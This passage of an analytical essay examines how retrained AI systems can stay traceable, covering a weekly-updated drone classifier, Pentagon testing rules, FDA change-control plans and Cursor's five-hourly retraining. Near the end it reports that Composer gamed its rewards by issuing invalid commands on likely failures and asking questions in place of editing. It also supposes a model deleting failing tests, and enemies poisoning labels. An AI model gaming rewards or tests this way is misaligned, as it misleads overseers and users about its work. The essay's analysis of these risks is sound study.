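| Recognised as enemy, of 900 enemy drones | 810 | 864 |
| Recognised as friendly, of 100 friendly drones | 98 | 90 |
| Correct overall | 90.8% | 95.4% |

The new version is clearly better overall. But if it mistook every friendly drone it misidentified for an enemy, it would have threatened ten friendly drones instead of two. Recognising friendly drones is a critical safety feature, so under the directive the engineers should not install this version until they fix it. A test report with only the overall score would not have shown the problem.

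A hundred friendly drones is also a small sample. As with the aircraft detector, showing an error rate below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 independent recordings without a mistake. Testers would need to repeat this test for every version, and a small base might not record 3,000 friendly flights in a year. The directive encourages automated testing and simulation, which would help if the simulated drones look enough like real ones.

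Someone has to label the new footage, and if the gun destroyed an object, there may be little left to show whether the label is right. The enemy also controls some of what the footage shows. An enemy that knew about the retraining could make small, unarmed drones fly like gulls for a week, hoping the labellers would label them as birds.

A workable plan would separate routine updates from larger changes. Each weekly version could go through the same automated tests, with separate limits for friendly drones and birds. A new kind of enemy drone, a new camera or a move to another region could require fresh trials with real aircraft. If a weapon needs senior review, the officials could approve the plan and its limits at the start, much as regulators approve planned changes to some medical devices.

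Record traceability is easy to provide here. If the network takes up 200 megabytes, a year of weekly versions fills about 10 gigabytes. If the gun shoots down a friendly drone in week 15, investigators can run the week-15 version on the same pictures and see whether it makes the same mistake. They can also compare it with the week-14 version and check what the engineers added in between.

Tracing would be much harder if the gun changed its own weights after every engagement. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board accepted that nobody could trace all the data for a system that learns from a continuous stream. It suggested automatically testing such systems with hypothetical cases throughout their lives, and thought the results could provide "a sufficient history of system operation". "Sufficient" is too strong, because such a history would show when the gun began to confuse gulls with drones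 but not which weights it had when it fired. The Board also noted that small devices at the front have little room for stored data. A drone that explodes on its target also destroys its log, unless it has already sent the log elsewhere.

### What testers must record

The Department of Defense's manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (December 2024), covers operational tests of AI. It turns parts of the traceability principle into tasks for named people.

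Test plans must specify when, how and how often developers train a model, and whether they train it during the tests. The plans must also use versions of both the model and the data to identify how the inputs and outputs of AI components have changed, and relate any change in performance to earlier tests. For the gun, a result from week 12 must therefore include the number of the version tested, so that nobody can use it as evidence for week 15 without saying what changed.

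Besides the usual training, validation and test sets, the manual requires a fourth set, which the testers keep to themselves. It must contain no recording from the other three and should include conditions the model has not seen. This protects against engineers who retrain every week and, perhaps without meaning to, gradually fit the network to a test they know.

Program managers must decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. Testers must make it possible to detect data drift, in which the inputs gradually stop resembling the training data, and must support going back to an earlier version if a new one performs badly. They are also supposed to help write contracts that give them access to the developer's datasets, training methods and trained weights, which would be far more access than a bank gets when it rents a closed model.

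The manual is less specific about causal traceability. Testers evaluate "interpretability", which the manual defines as the degree to which humans can interpret a model's decisions. They also evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does. The manual sets no minimum, so a tester could report that operators understood the gun's behaviour poorly, and the officials could still field it because it performed well.

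The manual focuses on supervised learning and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers the drone classifier but not the language model that advises staff. American bank supervisors made the same choice in their 2026 guidance.

### New orders in 2026

In January 2026 the department issued a new AI strategy. According to the GAO, the strategy prioritises speed, calls for an "AI first" force and requires models without supplier usage policies that might limit lawful military uses. Responsible AI, the department's programme for applying the ethical principles, remains part of its approach.

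In June, President Trump ordered the military and the national security agencies to speed up their use of AI (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons (*El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg story). In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the existing definitions needed only an update.

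The 90 days ended in early September, and it is unclear whether the department has finished the update. News outlets do not seem to have covered a new directive, but the department does not always announce such changes. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, NDTV's version of the Bloomberg story, reports that in April the department revised its doctrine on how the military chooses targets without telling the public. Until a new text appears, outsiders cannot know whether the "explainable" clause remains.

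Another document, a Pentagon instruction on software, does add a traceability duty. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, approved the instruction, which took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Its central rule, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, requires teams to record the "models, versions, and significant datasets" they use to generate or test software. The record becomes part of a package of evidence, similar to the list of components that suppliers already provide for software.

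This rule covers AI that helps write software. If a language model wrote the code that points the gun, the record would show which model and version wrote it, but not why it wrote a particular line. The missing explanation matters less here than it does for a decision about a target, because a programmer can read the line, and under the instruction AI-generated code counts as unverified until someone has reviewed it. People must also approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security. So a language model can contribute to a traceable weapon as long as its output is ordinary code, which engineers can test and link to requirements.

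### Unfinished work on responsible AI

The GAO published its audit on 14 October 2026. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February. Its 2022 plan for responsible AI contained 64 tasks meant to turn the principles into tools, processes and resources, and 29 were incomplete by April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

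The division in charge of this work had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council in which different parts of the department discuss the principles did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because, officials said, they were busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter, and the GAO warned that it could lapse again.

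The GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of them said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, which a 2021 memo set out. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Ten projects out of 378 are too few to describe the whole department, and some were at an early stage. Still, the answers about monitoring are worrying for any model that changes after deployment. The directive relies on monitoring to reveal when a system needs new tests, so a project without it could fail to notice that its evidence is out of date.

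Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal instruction. The directive does require AI in weapons to be consistent with the five ethical principles, but no similar directive covers a language model for staff officers.

### Speed, explanations and bans

People who put speed first argue that waiting is dangerous too. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this official policy in a memo on counter-drone systems that he signed in September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and interim approvals are possible when tests suggest low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*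 that Hegseth issued the corrected version in November. His new command for autonomous warfare has a similar purpose. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, describes it as a response to a purchasing system that can't keep pace with technology.

The drone classifier shows both the force of this argument and what it leaves out. Suppose the enemy sends five drones a day and testing a new version takes ten days. The new version recognises 96% of enemy drones instead of 90%, so waiting means missing about three more of the 50. Now suppose that 40 friendly drones fly past each day. Installing the new version without testing would cause about 32 more mistakes among 400 friendly flights, though the operator might stop some of them. With other numbers, it could be better to install the new version at once. But a commander can weigh the two risks only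 if someone has measured both, and the risk to friendly drones is measured by the tests.

The counter-drone memo also forbids the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. This makes sense when two services buy the same radar, but engineers may not know whether retraining a network has created new risk until they test it. The rule could therefore block the review needed to find out. The memo also sets a target of completing legal reviews within ten days after lawyers receive the necessary information. That is fast for the department but longer than the week between versions, so lawyers would have to approve the retraining plan instead of each set of weights.

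Another objection is that if "explainable" meant a causal account of every output, the military could not use language models at all, because circuit tracing is still far too slow and incomplete. The Pentagon is unlikely to accept that, since in June it announced a network of AI agents to help commanders with information and targeting. Supporters of such systems can point out that officers also rely on radar and satellites that they couldn't explain in detail, and that tests show how far to trust them.

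The comparison with radar works better for the drone classifier than for the language model. Testers can measure how often the classifier is wrong about drones because its task and possible answers are fixed. A staff officer can ask a language model almost anything, so a test on last month's questions may reveal little about the answer to today's. The Defense Innovation Board's idea that the required level of explanation should rise with the stakes is a good guide. A summary of supply records might need only a list of sources, but a recommendation to strike a building should come with evidence that the officer can check without the model, and the officer should have enough time to check it.

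Having enough time to read an explanation may be the harder condition to meet. According to NDTV, the revised targeting doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, and says the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. These statements can both be true, since the doctrine is about the future. But an explanation that takes two minutes to read is useless to someone who has ten seconds to stop a strike. Traceability could still help investigators afterwards, but any protection for people at the target would have to come from the system's design, its testing and the limits on its use.

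Critics of autonomous weapons want firmer limits. Human Rights Watch (2023), with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, urged the United States to make the senior reviews transparent, limit waivers and adopt prohibitions in national law. It also pointed out that the directive binds only the Department of Defense and not, for example, the CIA, which has used armed drones.

The case for a ban is strongest for weapons that change their own weights in the field, because the legal review, operational tests and operator training would all have covered an earlier version. An operator may have learned when to distrust the weapon, but its weaknesses may since have changed. The Board wrote in 2019 that traditional testing was insufficient for systems that learn continually and that these systems needed new research and standards.

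Weekly retraining largely addresses the objection that a weapon that cannot adapt will fail against an enemy that does, perhaps by hitting the wrong things. The gun can adapt to a new kind of drone within days, and every version that fires has a number and a test result. Letting the weapon learn on its own would offer much more only if it had to change within hours or in a place it cannot communicate from. The directive does not explicitly prohibit fielding a weapon that learns this way. Given what testers can currently measure, requiring weights to stay fixed between tests would have little downside for the military and would preserve the evidence on which its approvals depend.

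## Medical devices whose changes are approved in advance

American medical regulators already approve retraining plans like the one the drone classifier would need. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, including software that reads X-rays or warns that a patient is getting worse. Since the end of 2022, the law has explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a set of future changes together with the device.

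### Why retraining did not fit the old rules

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, reports that the agency had authorised several products that used machine learning, and that manufacturers had typically locked them before sale. A later change could require a new review if it introduced a risk of significant harm, altered a safeguard against such harm, or significantly affected clinical performance.

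Manufacturers usually retrain a model to change its performance, so retraining tended to require a review. A company that retrained every month could face twelve reviews a year. Correcting a model that worked badly for some group of patients could also require a review, which gave the company a reason to leave the flaw uncorrected.

The FDA proposed letting a manufacturer submit a plan with its first application. One part would describe what the algorithm might become, a "region of potential changes" around the original device. The other would describe how the manufacturer would make and test those changes. A manufacturer that stayed within the plan would only have to document each update.

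The proposal allowed broad changes. In one example, software looks for misplaced feeding tubes in chest X-rays and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. If the software became accurate enough, the manufacturer could let it alert nurses as well, without another review. In the FDA's later guidance, the same example covers better accuracy and additional X-ray machines but no longer mentions nurses. Leaving out nurse alerts is sensible, because a nurse who gets one may act before a radiologist has looked at the image.

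### The legal basis

The discussion paper warned that the FDA might need new powers. Congress provided them on 29 December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, lets a manufacturer change a device without a new application if the change is consistent with a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has approved.

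The section covers two of the routes to market. Premarket approval requires the manufacturer to show that its device is safe and effective. The 510(k) route requires it to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. On either route, the device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot sell an inadequate model by planning to improve it later. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA also accepts plans on a third route, De Novo, for new kinds of device that have no predicate.

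The U.S. Code also limits which version of a device can serve as a predicate. A competitor must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes made under the plan. Otherwise, changes the agency had never assessed individually could become the baseline for another company's device, whose own changes could become the baseline for a third. If the FDA later clears a new submission that includes the changes, the updated version can become a predicate.

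### The three parts of a plan

*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* explains what the FDA expects. The first final version is from December 2024, and National Law Review dates the current one to 18 August 2025. The details below come from the 2024 version, and the FDA's summary of the 2025 version describes the same three parts.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends that it include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These can include retraining on the same kind of data to improve performance, accepting that data from a new source such as another maker's scanner, and some changes for a particular group of patients within the original population.

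The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will carry out each change:

- how it will collect and label new data, and keep the test data away from the people who develop the model;
- which parts of the model it will retrain, and what will trigger retraining;
- how it will measure performance, and what result the new version must achieve;
- how it will install the update, inform users and watch for problems afterwards.

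Test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The manufacturer also has to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. Like the fixed limit on the hiring tool's weights, the comparison with the original keeps small declines from adding up.

The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together. For example, two updates might each raise a device's false alarm rate from 8% to 10%, within a limit of 11%, but together raise it to 12%.

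The FDA suggests connecting the first two parts with a traceability table, with a row for each planned change and columns for the data, retraining, testing and installation methods. The table applies requirements traceability to changes. Like learning assurance in aviation, it links a purpose to a test of the whole model without showing what any weight is for.

Plans can also make records easier to trace. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider, among other questions, how users will see which version produced a result, whether devices can be returned to an earlier version, and whether old patient data will be rerun on a new model. Rerunning would be useful for skin lesions, because a patient whose image an earlier version misjudged might still benefit from a call.

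The guidance is not binding, but an approved plan is. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seek to seize it or stop its sale. The EU AI Act's exception for planned changes (Article 43(4)) also relies on a plan, but the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own plan.

### Automatic updates and different versions in different hospitals

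A plan must state whether people or software will put each change into effect. The FDA treats automatic changes as continuous learning. It is willing to consider them, without promising approval, but warns that they add complexity. It recommends that manufacturers set clear boundaries on what the software can change and discuss the idea with the agency before they apply. All the examples in the guidance are hypothetical.

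The plan must also state whether every device will get the same update. If not, the manufacturer has to explain what local conditions justify the difference, and the labelling should describe the version each site is using. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular condition and installs the new version only at the hospitals concerned.

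Local versions are attractive because hospitals differ in their patients and equipment, but they are hard to test. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays a year to check feeding tubes, and 2% of them, or 20, show a misplaced tube. Even if the local version found all 20, the hospital could be 95% confident only that its true sensitivity, the share of misplaced tubes it finds, was above about 86%. Collecting 400 X-rays of misplaced tubes would take 20 years. A manufacturer can pool data from similar hospitals, but pooling more data makes the test less informative about any one hospital.

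### Which updates a plan would allow

The feeding-tube software is an example, though the numbers here are invented. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain it for new X-ray machines if sensitivity stays at 90% or more. For each new machine, the manufacturer collects a test set that it never uses for training. The set contains 400 X-rays of misplaced tubes, and three radiologists label every image. The plan also limits false alarms and requires the device to work as well as before on the old machines.

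A device with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% would find 360 of the 400 misplaced tubes on average, but it could easily find more by chance. The plan therefore sets the pass mark at 371, which such a device would reach in only about 4% of tests.

| Update | Test result | Does the plan allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for machine A | 376 of 400, with no loss on old machines | Yes, without a new submission |
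| Retraining for machine B | 365 of 400 | No. The manufacturer must record the failure and keep the old version |
| Retraining for machine C | 380 of 400, but only one radiologist labelled the images | No. The manufacturer did not follow the protocol and probably needs a new submission |
| Use of the same X-rays to detect collapsed lungs | As accurate as for feeding tubes | No. The plan doesn't include this task |
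| Use of CT scans | Any result | No. The plan covers only X-rays |

Machine B's result of 91% is above the floor, but it isn't strong enough evidence that the machine's true sensitivity is above the floor. Machine C had the best result but falls outside the plan, because labels from one radiologist may contain errors that three would have caught. The FDA gives a similar example, in which the manufacturer of the ventilator software has to change how it establishes the right answer. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the current guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change still needs a submission.

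Retraining can also produce an ability that nobody planned. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to detect dangerous instability more reliably. The new version is no better at that, but it can predict instability before it begins. The plan had no test for predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can advertise the new ability. The manufacturer happened to notice this ability, but a harmful side effect that none of the planned tests measured could go unnoticed.

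### What happens when manufacturers reuse a test set

New test images are expensive. If 2% of X-rays show a misplaced tube, a manufacturer must collect about 20,000 to find 400 such images. Collecting a new set for each of twelve updates a year would take about 240,000 X-rays, so the manufacturer has a strong reason to reuse the same 400 images.

The simplest danger is repeated attempts, since one version may do well by chance, as with the twenty aircraft detectors. If a manufacturer trains 20 versions, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, and tests each on its own 400 new images, there is roughly an even chance that at least one will pass. If the manufacturer tests all 20 on the same images, their results will tend to rise and fall together, so it is less likely that any will pass, but many will if the images happen to be unusually easy. Ten passes are therefore much weaker evidence when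 they come from the same test set than when each comes from a different one.

A second danger is that the developers gradually fit the model to the test. They can do this without training on the test images or even looking at them, as long as they know the scores.

Suppose the current version finds 360 of the 400. The developers make a small change that has no real effect on sensitivity. By chance, it helps with about four images and hurts with about four others, so the score typically moves by up to three in either direction. They keep the change if the score rises and discard it otherwise. Each attempt adds about one image to the score on average at first, and somewhat less later. After about fifteen attempts, the score could reach 371 and pass, although the device would still find only 90% of misplaced tubes in practice.

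Nobody in this example has to intend to cheat. Software that updated itself and kept whichever version scored best would do the same thing, probably much faster.

The FDA has recognised the problem since 2019, when it proposed that plans include measures to limit how much information leaks from a reused test set. The FDA now suggests that manufacturers explain how they will prevent bias if they test on the same data several times. It does not prescribe a method. There are several reasonable ones:

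- An independent laboratory could hold the images and report only whether a version passed. This slows the leak, but each answer still reveals a little.
- The manufacturer could replace some of the images after each update, and all of them after a fixed number of tests.
- The plan could limit the number of attempts and raise the pass mark to allow for them.

To keep the overall chance of a wrong pass below 5% over 20 attempts, the pass mark would have to rise from 371 to about 377. A good version that really found 94% of misplaced tubes would pass at the original mark nearly nine times in ten, but at the higher mark less than half the time. The calculation accounts only for repeated attempts, because it assumes that the developers don't use earlier scores to design the next version.

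The count of attempts should include failures. The FDA lets a manufacturer repeat a test if it finds that a failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, presumably something like a batch of corrupted files. That is fair, but a company can search harder for flaws in a test it failed than in one it passed. If the manufacturer logged every test with its date, version and result, an inspector could see how many attempts a successful update took.

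### Devices built on language models

The guidance applies to any device software that uses an AI model, so a device built on a large language model could have a plan too. The FDA is still working out how to assess such devices. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee devoted its first meeting, in November 2024, to generative AI and discussed its use in mental health care a year later.

Language models fit the existing categories badly. In 2019 the FDA defined a locked algorithm as one that does not change with use and gives the same result each time for the same input. A language model that samples its tokens at random can give different results for the same input, so it does not meet this definition even if its weights never change. Testers would have to run each case several times and count how often the answer is unsafe.

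A specific plan is also harder to write for a model that answers patients' questions about their medicines than for the feeding-tube software, which has one task and a right answer for each image. The model can produce an unlimited number of replies, and retraining it to explain side effects more clearly might change its advice on doses. A plan would be much easier to write for a narrow device, such as one that uses a language model only to extract a cancer's stage from a written report.

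A manufacturer that rents its model from a developer also runs the same risk as the hiring tool's provider, that the developer will replace the model. If the plan doesn't include the new model, the manufacturer would probably need a new submission to use it. It should therefore insist on a fixed version, and on enough notice to prepare a submission before the developer withdraws that version.

Some software for clinicians is exempt from these rules because US law does not treat it as a medical device. The FDA's 2026 guidance on decision-support software explains the conditions for this exemption, including that health professionals must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images, such as the feeding-tube device, cannot qualify.

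Suppose a language model reads a patient's notes and recommends a lower dose of a drug. If it cites a blood test that shows poor kidney function and a guideline that recommends lower doses for such patients, a doctor can check both. Checking them shows whether the recommendation is justified but not what caused it, as with the intelligence reports on the convoy. Requiring such citations is a good condition when the doctor has time to read the evidence, but a weak one when the doctor handles sixty recommendations an hour.

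The condition also affects how the software can change. A product outside the device rules needs no FDA plan for updates, so its manufacturer could replace the model every week without passing any test the agency had reviewed. The doctor's review is then the main safeguard, and it has to work for every version.

### Is proof of performance enough?

Apart from the condition for decision-support software, these rules mostly concern how well a device performs and seldom why it gives an answer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London defends putting performance first. Doctors accepted aspirin and lithium because they worked. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that the way lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain.

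London also argues that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible mechanism can be a worse guide than a careful trial. For example, patients with many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs to suppress those beats. In a large trial in the late 1980s, the drugs suppressed the beats, but more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

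London concludes that regulators should require evidence that an AI system is accurate and reliable for a defined task, and should not reject a more accurate system because nobody can explain it. Rudin, who wants readable models for important decisions, disputes the assumption that readability usually reduces accuracy. But London's argument is strong when the most accurate model is opaque, because a clear explanation of why a tumour was missed does not help the patient.

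His argument is weaker when the patients or the equipment change. Suppose that the hospitals that supplied the feeding-tube data use portable X-ray machines for their sickest patients, whose tubes are more often misplaced. The model learns to treat the look of a portable image as a sign of a misplaced tube. It finds 96% of misplaced tubes on portable images but only 70% on images from fixed machines. In the test set, 85% of the misplaced tubes are on portable images, so the overall sensitivity is

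0.85 × 96% + 0.15 × 70% = 92%.

Another hospital buys the device. Only 40% of its misplaced tubes are on portable images, so the sensitivity there is

0.40 × 96% + 0.60 × 70% = 80%.

The model has not changed, and the original test was conducted honestly. Someone who knew that the model used the look of the image could have predicted the failure. Without that knowledge, the hospital might take a long time to notice. With 20 misplaced tubes a year, the device would miss an average of four instead of one or two, but even a device that still had a sensitivity of 92% would miss four or more in about 7% of years.

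London could reply that the remedy is better testing. If the manufacturer had reported results separately for portable and fixed machines, it would have found the weakness without studying the model's internals. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider which patient groups and imaging methods need separate evaluation. Such testing would be enough here, but a manufacturer can't test every combination of age, illness, machine and hospital. Knowing something about the mechanism helps it choose which ones to test.

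A case from the 1990s, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues in 2015, shows how useful that knowledge can be. Researchers trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, made of readable rules, learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the data because hospitals gave those patients intensive care. Sending them home would have removed the treatment that lowered their risk. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but the researchers decided against using it because it might have learned the same pattern, or others they couldn't see.

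A test on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the rule. A trial in which the model decided who went home could have revealed the danger, but only by putting patients at risk. London's standard is still defensible if "performance" means the results of using the system, not just the accuracy of its predictions. Even then, examining the mechanism can rule out a dangerous system before the trial starts.

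Manufacturers do not need a full causal trace for this. An engineer can change one detail of the input and run the model again, as with the CV in the hiring example. The change might be covering a label printed on portable images or removing a diagnosis of asthma from a patient's record. Such tests find only the problems that someone suspects, but they take little enough effort to repeat for every version.

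Repeating the tests matters because the comparison with aspirin works best for a locked model. An aspirin tablet today contains the same compound that patients took a century ago, so old evidence about it still counts. A retrained model may fail on different patients than the trial version did, so a manufacturer that relies on performance alone needs new results for each version, including some from the hospitals that will use it.

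## Coding assistants retrained on their users' reactions

A manufacturer with an approved plan might retrain its medical device once a month. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has described replacing a large learned model as often as every five hours while programmers were using it. Each version's weights stay fixed while it answers, but what users do with its answers changes the next version.

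Two posts on Cursor's website explain the method, but they give the company's own figures and omit the sample sizes an outsider would need to judge the reported gains. SpaceX has since bought the company, completing the purchase in August 2026, according to Cursor (2026). Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that Cursor was renamed Grok Build on 30 November. It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle continues under the new owner.

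### Rewards from the Tab key

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that predicts a programmer's next action and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. The retrained version came out in September 2025 (C# Corner, *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

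In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance *p* of being accepted, the average reward for showing it is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted therefore has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of -0.15. The model maximizes its average reward by making no suggestion when the chance is below 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

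Training lets the model vary its behaviour at random, then adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. It needs reactions to the current version, because reactions to an older version no longer show how the current one behaves. Cursor therefore had to release each new checkpoint to users before it could train the next, and each round of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

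The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 303. The acceptance rate would rise almost entirely because rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to 487.

Cursor could have added a filter instead of retraining the model. Jackson and colleagues describe a filter that a researcher found in GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, in 2022. It used a formula to calculate a score from 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. An engineer could use such a formula to see why a suggestion did not appear. Cursor wanted a more general method and trained the model itself to decide when to show a suggestion. That decision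 is now part of the model's weights, so there is no separate part to inspect.

### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's model for larger jobs, in which it edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how the company retrains it in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which Cursor published on 26 March 2026:

1. The current checkpoint serves users, and software in the editor records how they respond.
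2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new checkpoint runs through sets of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

Cursor ran an A/B test that gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before an answer fell by 10.3%. Cursor released the new versions through Auto, the setting in which it picks the model, so a programmer might not have known that the model had changed during the day.

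The company also found that training had exploited two flaws in the rewards. First, Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model was not penalized for these commands but was penalized for failed attempts at a task. It learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Second, a bad edit lowered the reward but a clarifying question didn't, so Composer asked more questions and edited less. Staff noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward.

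Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder for a model to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and complain if it isn't. Their argument holds for failures users can see, but a clarifying question can look like politeness, and it was monitoring that exposed the second flaw. An edit that contains a security hole may stay in the code for years because nobody has noticed the hole, and a model rewarded for edits that persist would be rewarded for that one.

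### What 1,750 versions a year would require

A new checkpoint every five hours would be 1,752 a year (24 × 365 / 5). This is an upper limit, because Cursor wrote "as often as" and some checkpoints presumably fail their tests. To trace an answer, an investigator would need to know which version produced it and to have that version's weights, its test results and a link to the data that changed it.

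A digest of the weights can identify a version, but each answer must also carry that digest. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) propose tagging every response with the full configuration that produced it and watching for statistical shifts. They find that mainstream serving software does neither. Ordinary monitoring would miss many changes because a model that has got worse still returns plausible answers at normal speed. They cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months.

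The company has to store the weights, because nobody can regenerate them from the data. Repeating a training run on the same computers gives different weights, as small differences in rounding build up over millions of steps. For a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, a year's 1,752 checkpoints would fill about 1.75 petabytes, which is expensive but feasible for a company that trains such models. The interactions would take up much less space, about 21 terabytes a year at three billion tokens per cycle and four bytes per token.

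Deleting data is harder than keeping it. If a customer discovered that cycle 100 used confidential code and demanded its removal, Cursor could delete the file, but by the end of the year 1,652 later checkpoints would descend from the one trained on it. Hohensinner and colleagues found no general method for erasing data from a trained model. Deleting the file would also remove part of the evidence for why that checkpoint changed.

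Reviewing each version for an hour would be a full-time job for one person, so automated tests have to do nearly all the reviewing. They should compare each version with a fixed earlier one as well as the last, as the FDA recommends for medical devices. Otherwise, at this pace, an unnoticeable loss of 0.02 percentage points per version could add up to two points in three weeks. A coding assistant is not on the EU AI Act's high-risk list, so Cursor does not have to decide whether such an update is a substantial modification. A hiring tool or medical device updated this often would need a plan approved or assessed in advance, and the plan would be useful only if somebody could check these records against it.

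The history of each version also extends beyond Cursor. Willison (2026) quotes Kimi, the AI brand of the Chinese developer Moonshot, confirming reports that its model Kimi K2.5 is the foundation of Composer 2. Cursor names the same model as the base of Composer 2.5. A complete record would therefore cover Moonshot's training data, Cursor's own training and any updates from users' reactions.

According to Cesarano and Monperrus, existing formats for recording how software was made cannot represent such a history, because they were designed for products that have one parent and a build that anyone can repeat. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of LAION-5B, a set of five billion captioned images. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in it and recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. No software linked the dataset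 to those models, so nobody could list them automatically.

### Which interactions caused a change?

Suppose Composer starts deleting failing tests instead of repairing the code. If Cursor has kept every checkpoint and the change was sudden, an engineer can easily find the version that introduced it by testing the middle version of the year, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Eleven rounds are enough for 1,752 versions. The search for a cause then narrows to the interactions from one cycle. A gradual change might have no clear starting point.

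Influence functions are the best-known method for ranking those suspects. They estimate how a model's error on one example, z′, would change if it had trained without another example, z:

influence of z on z′ = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the error, and its gradient, ∇L, measures how quickly the error changes as each weight changes. H, the Hessian, measures how the gradient of the average training error changes, and so how far the weights would move if one example were removed. Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives the predicted change in error.

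A model with one weight is enough to show the calculation. The weight is the number of lines to suggest, and the error for each user is half the squared difference between that number and the number the user wanted. Ten users wanted 5 lines on average, so training sets the weight to 5. One of them wanted 14. To find out how much her data helped with a new user who wants 8, one needs:

- her gradient, 5 − 14 = −9;
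- the new user's gradient, 5 − 8 = −3;
- the Hessian, which is 1 for this error.

The influence is (−3) × 1 × (−9) = 27, and dividing by ten gives 2.7. The formula predicts that the error for the new user would rise by 2.7 without her data. The actual rise would be 3.5, from 4.5 to 8, because the other nine users wanted 4 lines on average. The estimate is too low because the formula calculates the effect of slightly reducing her weight in the data and extrapolates linearly to removing her completely.

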